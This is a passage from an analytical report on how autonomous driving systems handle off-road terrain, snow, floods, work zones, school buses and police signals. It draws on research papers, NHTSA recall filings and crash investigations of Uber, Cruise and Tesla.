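Many current systems build on Stanley's idea of learning from the vehicle's own sensors. *RoadRunner* (2024) trained a network to predict the traversability of distant ground, using labels made in hindsight from data the vehicle gathered as it drove on. The network's average squared error was about half that of X-Racer, an earlier system. X-Racer was already accurate close to the vehicle, and RoadRunner's advantage was clearest beyond 25 metres.

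*Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a continuous autonomous drive of 5.5 kilometres at an average of 27 kilometres an hour. The researchers acknowledge one weakness: the method assumes the vehicle always drives on traversable ground. This resembles the gap in imitation learning that Ross and Bagnell described. A vehicle that never gets stuck collects plenty of examples of good ground but hardly any of ground that would trap it.

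Besides data, sensing and reaction time limit speed. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself off-road at 6 to 10 metres a second. At higher speeds, motion smears the sensor readings, and the truck gets too close to obstacles before it can react.

### Snow and dirt on public roads

Robotaxi companies have said much more about snow than about dirt roads, probably because they want customers in northern cities. Waymo said in October 2025 that its cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was working on snowier weather (*Creating an all-weather Driver*, 2025). It then tested in snow with people behind the wheel, including in the mountain town of Truckee (KUNR, *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification*, 2026). Waymo said its cars could detect snowbanks and drive around them, but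 it was still working on where to let passengers out when a snowbank blocked the kerb (Hunt, *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*, 2026).

Denver had a warm, dry winter, which limited what Waymo could learn there. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) reports the company's view that this did not matter much, because what one car learns in Minneapolis benefits the whole fleet. That is plausible for falling snow and slippery surfaces, but less certain for ploughing and road closures, which Waymo told Hunt each city handles differently.

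Waymo designed the system in its newer Ojai vehicle to cope better with snow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). In July the company announced that it would begin offering rides in Denver (Baeza Garcia, *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities*, 2026). By November both Waymo and Tesla were bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Experts cited in Hughes's *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (2026) consider snow a solvable problem that will take more training data and time. Most of this evidence consists of company statements and selected footage, and none of it includes a failure rate. It is therefore better evidence of where the companies intend to drive in winter than of how well their cars will perform.

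Even less public evidence exists about dirt roads. Robotaxis serve cities, where few passengers need to travel on them. Among Level 2 systems, General Motors' Super Cruise allows hands-free driving only on roads that the company has already mapped. Tesla's supervised system has no such restriction, so an owner can try it on an unpaved road. The fact that it switches on there is weak evidence that it can drive competently, because the human driver has to correct its mistakes.

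### A hard limit or a second specialism

The Brazilian networks learned from only about 4,500 images, which is evidence that rough ground is not a hard limit for learned systems and that the right kind of data helps. *VLA-R* (2025) describes a robot that learned to drive among trees, stumps and rocks from about two hours of manual driving, with less than four hours of training on one graphics card. The robot reportedly also coped in dense woodland, for which the researchers had collected no training data.

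Off-road driving therefore looks more like a difficult second specialism than a hard limit. Training on off-road data does not guarantee good results where they matter most. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (2026) groups terrain by how easily a vehicle can cross it. An established network trained on RELLIS-3D scored 83 percent on rough ground but only 28 percent on bumpy ground.

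General-purpose models did poorly without further training. Min and colleagues prompted vision-language models to plan three seconds of driving from ORAD-3D images. The best of three set-ups failed in 56 percent of cases and the worst in 83 percent, and all three had an average path error of over 2 metres. These were 2025 models, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest current ones can do. *FastRoverVLA* (Zhao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 0.33 metres on the same dataset for a system built for off-road driving. The comparison is loose, because that system also uses the vehicle's measured motion, and neither test had the model control a vehicle.

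Pretrained models look more useful as a starting point. *WildOS* (2026) describes a robot that uses visual features from large pretrained models, with one component trained on just 350 annotated images. After testing it off-road, the researchers sent it into a built-up area without retraining it. When it found a road blocked, it turned round and reached its goal through an alley. The researchers describe only a couple of these urban runs and give no success rate, but a purely specialised system should find this kind of transfer difficult.

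Pretraining on images cannot fully teach a model which ground is passable, because that also depends on the vehicle. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) started with visual features learned from images of Earth and adapted them using 45 kilometres of driving by NASA's Perseverance rover, so that the model could learn which ground that rover can cross.

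## Recall filings on flooded roads, freeway work zones and school buses

Most of the evidence so far concerns research models. Robotaxi companies publish few details of how their own cars fail, but recall filings are an exception. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which publishes the report. Each report describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy.

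Robotaxi recalls are usually software updates that don't require a trip to a garage. Waymo owns its cars, and Electrek (2026) likens its recalls to a bug fix that goes out to every vehicle at once. A recall therefore counts every vehicle that ran the affected software, even if few of them malfunctioned. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars over flooding but describes only one event in the recall.

Waymo has its cars' records, so its filings are a good source for dates and sequences of events, but the company also has commercial and legal reasons to choose its words carefully. In its filings on floods, work zones and school buses, Waymo left blank the field on NHTSA's form for the cause of the defect, so readers have to infer the causes from its descriptions of the defects and remedies.

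Five Waymo recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 concern atypical situations:

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | New software, already installed |
| 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy to follow |
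| 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway work zones | New software, installed in June |
| 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy to follow |
| 26E087, November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off against a police officer's signal | New software, already installed |

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo writes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed, but does not mention what happened next. According to Electrek, the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas, and this was the second flood incident there within two weeks.

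Waymo's definition of the defect covers only faster roads, where its cars may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The software therefore registered the hazard, but the car's response was too weak.

Slowing down makes sense for a shallow puddle but does little good in deep water, and cars have trouble judging depth. Suppose turning round takes five minutes and driving into deep water does as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes. The car should then turn round whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 5 in 10,000. After heavy rain, a car strictly following this rule would probably refuse to cross harmless puddles all over the city. Developers can either improve the depth estimate or let the cars accept more risk, which keeps them moving but will occasionally send one into deep water.

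Stopping on a fast road is also risky because the driver behind may not expect it. That may be why the defect affected only faster roads, although Waymo does not give a reason.

Waymo applied an interim remedy on the day of the event. It narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Nothing in the filing suggests that this changed how a car responds to deep water. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, and told it to file an amended report.

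About a month after the restrictions took effect, another series of storms arrived, and Waymo suspended service in six US cities after its cars drove onto flooded roads, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Footage from Atlanta showed one car in water almost up to its headlights. That car may have been on a slower street that the restrictions did not cover, or the flood may have come sooner than forecast. Either way, such restrictions work only if someone knows in advance which roads will flood.

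At least five Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, by the mayor's count, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. The company had monitored the storm for hours beforehand and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. Downtown received 2.31 inches of rain that day, the most for the date since 1918 and nearly as much as the city gets in an average November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

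One car stopped at Oak and Cole streets in the lane with the shallowest water and blocked other traffic. Amy Gutiérrez, a passenger in a car at another flooded junction, said Waymo's staff tried for half an hour before they could move it remotely to the right-hand lane. A third car was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

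Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as seemingly unable or unwilling to drive through water, and the videos make it hard to tell which. If the stops were deliberate, they were a safer mistake than the San Antonio car's. But a careful human driver would stop before the water or take another street. A car that stops in the middle of a flooded junction obstructs other traffic, even if the stop counts as a minimal risk condition.

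Before the next storm, on 23 November, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. and did not say when it would resume. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It had also paused its San Francisco service after a flash flood warning on 25 December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

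Pausing the service reliably avoids floods, but it does not make the cars better at handling them. Seven months after the San Antonio incident, the Los Angeles Times still described Waymo's response to the recall as tighter weather limits plus software safeguards that the company had said it was working on.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo's filing on work zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers two groups of events. In the first, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and drove past them into freeway construction zones. The road authorities had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have added them to its maps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to deal with closures.

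The second group of incidents happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

The second reason could apply where lanes merge ahead of roadworks, traffic brakes and bunches up, and a gap between two cones leads to an empty lane. If the planner penalises getting close to a braking lorry more than crossing a line of cones, it will rate the empty lane as safer, even when the software has recognised every cone. Because of the "and/or", we cannot tell how many of the seven cars made this mistake and how many did not recognise the work zone at all.

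Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when their Waymo drove through a construction zone and police chased it. Slade told reporters that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. This is one frightened passenger's recollection, but it is consistent with Waymo's statement that cars could "drive at speed" in these zones.

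Shared software partly explains the clusters of five cars in a day and seven in a day. If a human driver misreads a confusing set of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place until somebody intervenes.

Waymo installed the remedy between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when there are signs that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned work zones and to give cars more remote assistance if they entered one.

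Waymo had more freeway incidents in November. Three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 to open up a gap, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from all of the state's freeways. A department spokesperson called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets too, though its cars still drive on ordinary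 streets.

Waymo then filed recall 26E086, on closed freeway lanes. It lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). In the first eight, the cars did not correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. The last three happened even though Waymo had tightened its limits on freeway driving on 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

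The June remedy may have made each mile safer, even though the spring filing describes 13 entries in 38 days and the autumn filing describes 11 in 40 days. The fleet had grown in the meantime, and Waymo had expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and it has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period. But the remedy clearly did not teach the cars to stay out of closed lanes in general, and the DMV now wants Waymo to show that they can.

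### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed the recall on hand signals, 26E087, at the same time. On 8 May 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

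Waymo found that its software did not reliably follow an officer's command while the officer was temporarily hidden, according to Tiền Phong. This is an odd gap, since driving software routinely tracks a pedestrian who briefly disappears behind a van, and a human driver would hardly think of remembering a command as a separate skill. But here the software had to retain an instruction, which stays in force until somebody cancels it, even when the officer is out of view.

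The company linked only this one collision to the fault and finished installing new software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Nobody has published how often its cars meet officers directing traffic, so the failure rate is unknown.

### School buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. While these are in use, other drivers generally have to stop and wait, even if they are coming the other way on an undivided road. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. School buses are common, but the stopping rule is unusual because a driver may have to wait with a clear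 lane ahead.

NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a television station broadcast a video of a 22 September incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street, facing the right side of a stopped school bus, and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop arm.

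Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the most informative of its filings. Its cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features were not new and had not caused this problem before. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. The failure then went like this:

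1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. Using the new predictions, the software wrongly calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The features for priority vehicles responded by moving the car out of the way.
4. The car drove past the bus while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

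Moving out of the way is good behaviour when a city bus is trying to pull out, and a better prediction method is useful, but the combination caused the failure. Tests of either part alone could easily have missed it. The failure is a practical example of the weak connections between modules that Guan and colleagues describe.

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while looking into a rise in cars passing buses. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

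The new prediction method cannot explain every case. Waymo's engineers were investigating "increased rates" of such events, which implies that cars had sometimes passed buses before the change. Blad reports that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

Violations also continued after the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that film passing cars, had recorded 19 violations by early December. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that a software update would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of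 those five cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that no longer explained violations by late January, when the district's count had reached 23. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road on school-day mornings and afternoons.

### The right question and the wrong answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation in January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account of one case, describes a vehicle passing a bus in a quite different way.

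At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two lanes in each direction with no barrier between them. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

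The November fix did not apply here, because the car moved off on a human assistant's advice rather than to clear the way for a bus. The car's software had identified the one fact that mattered, but the system failed when the assistant, who had general knowledge that cars lack, got that fact wrong. The NTSB has not published what the assistant could see or how long they had to answer.

The case also raises a design question about how much weight one answer should carry. Suppose that the car's software put the chance of active signals at 90 percent, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

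0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

With these invented figures, there is about a one-in-six chance that a car that drives on would pass a bus while children are boarding. Waiting a little longer or asking a second assistant would do little harm by comparison. But a car that readily overrules its assistants will sometimes stay stopped for a parked, empty bus until someone comes to retrieve the car.

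The five human drivers are relevant to risk because people break this law often enough that Waymo's safety board considered their record when it decided on the recall. A robotaxi that breaks it less often than people do would still be an improvement. But the human drivers probably failed for other reasons, such as impatience or inattention, and the last of them may have just followed the Waymo car.

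### Recognition, decision and the learned parts

In several of these cases, the car detected the hazard and then did the wrong thing. The San Antonio car detected the water, the car at the junction obeyed the officer at first, and many of the cars that passed school buses had already stopped for them. The clearest exception is the Phoenix cars, which did not recognise the signs for closed ramps. Better detectors alone would not have prevented most of these failures, as was also the case with the simulated planner PlanT 2.0.

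However, recognition failures and decision failures are harder to tell apart than they appear in the filings. "Detected potentially untraversable flood water" could mean that the software was nearly certain, or that it put the chance at 5 percent. The planner's decision was reckless if the software was nearly certain, but at 5 percent the planner may have responded reasonably to a poor estimate, and the fault would lie mainly with recognition.

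The filings do not always show whether a learned part was at fault. In the flood, work-zone and school bus filings, Waymo writes about "features", "software" and "methods" but never mentions training data or neural networks. The school bus filing comes closest to showing this. Waymo trains models to predict how other road users will move, so the new prediction method was probably a learned model. The features for priority vehicles sound more like a rule that engineers designed, though Waymo could have trained the car to behave this way. If both guesses are right, a learned part triggered an old rule in a situation its designers had not considered.

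In the other cases, it is harder to tell whether a learned model or hand-written code caused the failure. Engineers may have set the ranking of freeway hazards by hand, or a model may have learned it from recorded driving in which people seldom had to choose between cones and a braking lorry. The car may have lost the command to stop at the junction because a network used only the last few seconds of sensor data, or because ordinary code cleared the command when the officer disappeared. The flood filing contains no evidence for either kind of cause.

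The recalls are therefore evidence about complete driving services, including their maps, rules, learned models and remote staff. They are weaker evidence about the limits of learning itself, because a company that wrote all its software by hand could also have produced the school bus fault.

The filings offer some evidence of how far a correction carries over to other cases. After the June remedy, Waymo's cars kept entering lanes that cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles had closed. A driver who understands that a lane is closed because people are working in it doesn't need to be taught each way of closing it separately. Waymo's cars apparently still needed to be taught some of them, although without a rate per mile we can't tell how many closures they had learned to handle in the meantime.

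### NHTSA's query into the school bus fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the school bus fix had worked and what had caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's opening document, RQ26006, reports that NHTSA identified "a large number of reported incidents" and said most happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA kept the total confidential and listed only eight citations from the Austin district. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

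The monthly rate of incidents may have fallen after the fix, even though most of them happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following year, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. If NHTSA's count stops earlier in 2026, the same numbers would mean a smaller improvement. In either case, the cars kept passing buses after Waymo believed it had solved the problem.

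Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Some events also lead to no citation, including the first one that Waymo linked to the original fault, which the company found through its own monitoring.

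The causes of the later incidents matter more than their number. On East Oltorf Street, the car drove on because of a remote assistant's answer, which no change to the features for priority vehicles could have prevented. If NHTSA finds that most of the later incidents also had causes outside those features, then Waymo's fix worked as intended, and the cars were failing around school buses for more than one reason.

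## Crash investigations and mass stoppages

A recall filing contains only what the manufacturer chooses to explain, but after a serious crash, outside investigators can sometimes obtain the car's records and work out what its software detected and decided at each moment. They did this for a fatal Uber crash in 2018 and a Cruise crash in 2023. Less is public about a group of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust, and about two events, in San Francisco and Wuhan, that stopped many robotaxis at once.

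### A woman pushing a bicycle

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified her:

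| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
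| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted where an object would go by combining its past positions with a goal typical of its type, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded those positions. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this.

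Labelling Herzberg consistently would have helped only if the label had been "pedestrian". The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles in the next lane would stay there. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross where there was no crossing, but only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking.

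The car was about 22 metres from her when the software recognised the emergency. Uber had limited automated braking to 7 metres per second squared. If avoiding a crash required harder braking, the software did not brake at all for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within the limit still could not prevent a crash after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

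The police calculated that the car could slow at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact might not have avoided the crash, because brakes take a moment to build up force, but it would have made the impact far slower than the actual 39 mph.

Uber introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. False alarms are a problem for any detector of rare hazards. But Uber's solution depended on the operator watching the road, and the car did not alert her when the delay began.

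The safety driver was looking down, towards the place where she had put her phone, from six seconds until about one second before impact. She had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking there, on a route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. It also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to an automated system because they seldom have to intervene.

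The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Still, this narrow safety feature would probably have done better here than Uber's full driving system.

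The Tempe crash is weak evidence about the limits of learning. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian consistently, but engineers had also chosen to discard an object's past positions when its label changed, give some objects no goal and delay braking. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, although Uber was testing its fix on a crash whose details it already knew.

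### A person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was stopped next to a human-driven Nissan at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and into the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

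Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the robotaxi's part from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car had several chances to react:

- While the woman was in its own lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived.
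- About 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, its own predictions had the woman and the Nissan on courses that could meet. The software did not consider that two other road users might collide.
- The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the second impact, in view of the robotaxi's camera. Within a second, the software lost continuous track of her.
- She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.5 metres ahead. Immediate braking would have avoided her completely. The car sent the brake command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

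Cruise staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track someone through such a collision. It is certainly rare for a person to be thrown in from the next lane, but not for someone to be stranded in a traffic lane with a car approaching, and many drivers would slow down for that alone.

The car's next actions made her injuries worse. Its front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. The car's body had blocked much of the lidar's view of her, and the software wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car. One-twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent attributed this manoeuvre to software errors about where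 the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was.

The car never recognised that she was underneath. Her body held it back and made a wheel spin. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

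Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see from the video that it had hit a person, but the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that waiting for their confirmation before moving would have avoided the dragging. A rule requiring confirmation would have had to cover every collision, because a car that mistakes a run-over for a bump on the side would not identify it as a case that needs confirmation. The rule would also leave cars blocking the road after many harmless scrapes.

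Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. A driver who sees a person vanish in front of the car and then feels a bump can work out where that person probably is. The Cruise crash is therefore better evidence than the Tempe crash that driving sometimes requires reasoning about things the sensors no longer show. But a crude rule to stay still would have prevented the dragging without any human-like reasoning.

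### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA suspects a different kind of failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which may not detect when its cameras are giving it poor information. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to take over when the camera images are not good enough. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect degraded camera vision and warn the driver.

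NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 based on four crash reports. By 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. An upgrade to this second stage means that NHTSA has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The analysis can end in a recall, or NHTSA can close the case without finding a defect.

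On 28 November 2023 in Rimrock, Arizona, a Tesla running FSD hit and killed a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her vehicle after an earlier collision, according to CBT News. The Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had warned the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes further crashes, found in Tesla's answers, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

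Degraded vision is hard to detect from the images alone. Thick fog can hide a car ahead so that the road looks empty, and a network can assign high confidence to its reading of the misleading image. A second sensor can reveal the error, for example when radar detects a vehicle that the camera software missed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but the document's contents are not public.

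Warnings involve the same compromise between false alarms and missed hazards as Uber's brakes. If a car warned its driver whenever the sun was low, the driver would learn to ignore the warnings. NHTSA wants to know what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

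The human driver is a weaker backup in these conditions than in most others. Low sun that blinds a camera can also blind the driver, as seems to have happened in Rimrock. NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was struggling or that they had to intervene. The letter quotes a Tesla post which said that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". NHTSA asks whether this and 14 similar examples match what the system can do.

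Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on false detections and the radar document. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in mid-October 2026, reports no outcome. The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD's warnings can fail, but they cannot show that FSD is worse in fog or glare than people driving without it, who also crash in those conditions.

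### A city of dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's robotaxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote assistance before moving. So many did this at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

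Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in batches. It has not published how many cars got stuck or how long they waited.

The cars' software apparently included the rule for a dark signal. The cars had difficulty because of a safety check that Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small, and that had worked in smaller outages. A model with invented numbers shows why such a check can fail abruptly.

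Suppose that 800 robotaxis are on the road and each normally requests help from a remote assistant once an hour, or about 13 requests a minute for the whole fleet. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, about seven assistants are busy on average. The cars run into trouble independently, so their requests rarely bunch up. More than 15 assistants would be busy less than 0.2 percent of the time, so a staff of 40 looks generous.

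Then the power fails, and each car has a question for every five minutes of driving. The fleet would ask 160 questions a minute, but 40 assistants can answer only 80. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest ask no more than 80 a minute:

cars still driving = answers per minute × minutes of driving per question = 80 × 5 = 400

The other 400 cars are stopped, each for about five minutes at a time. If the assistants need a minute per answer because the scenes are confusing, only 200 cars are driving and 600 are stopped, for 15 minutes at a time. Real conditions could be worse, because stopped cars cause jams, which give other cars more reasons to request help.

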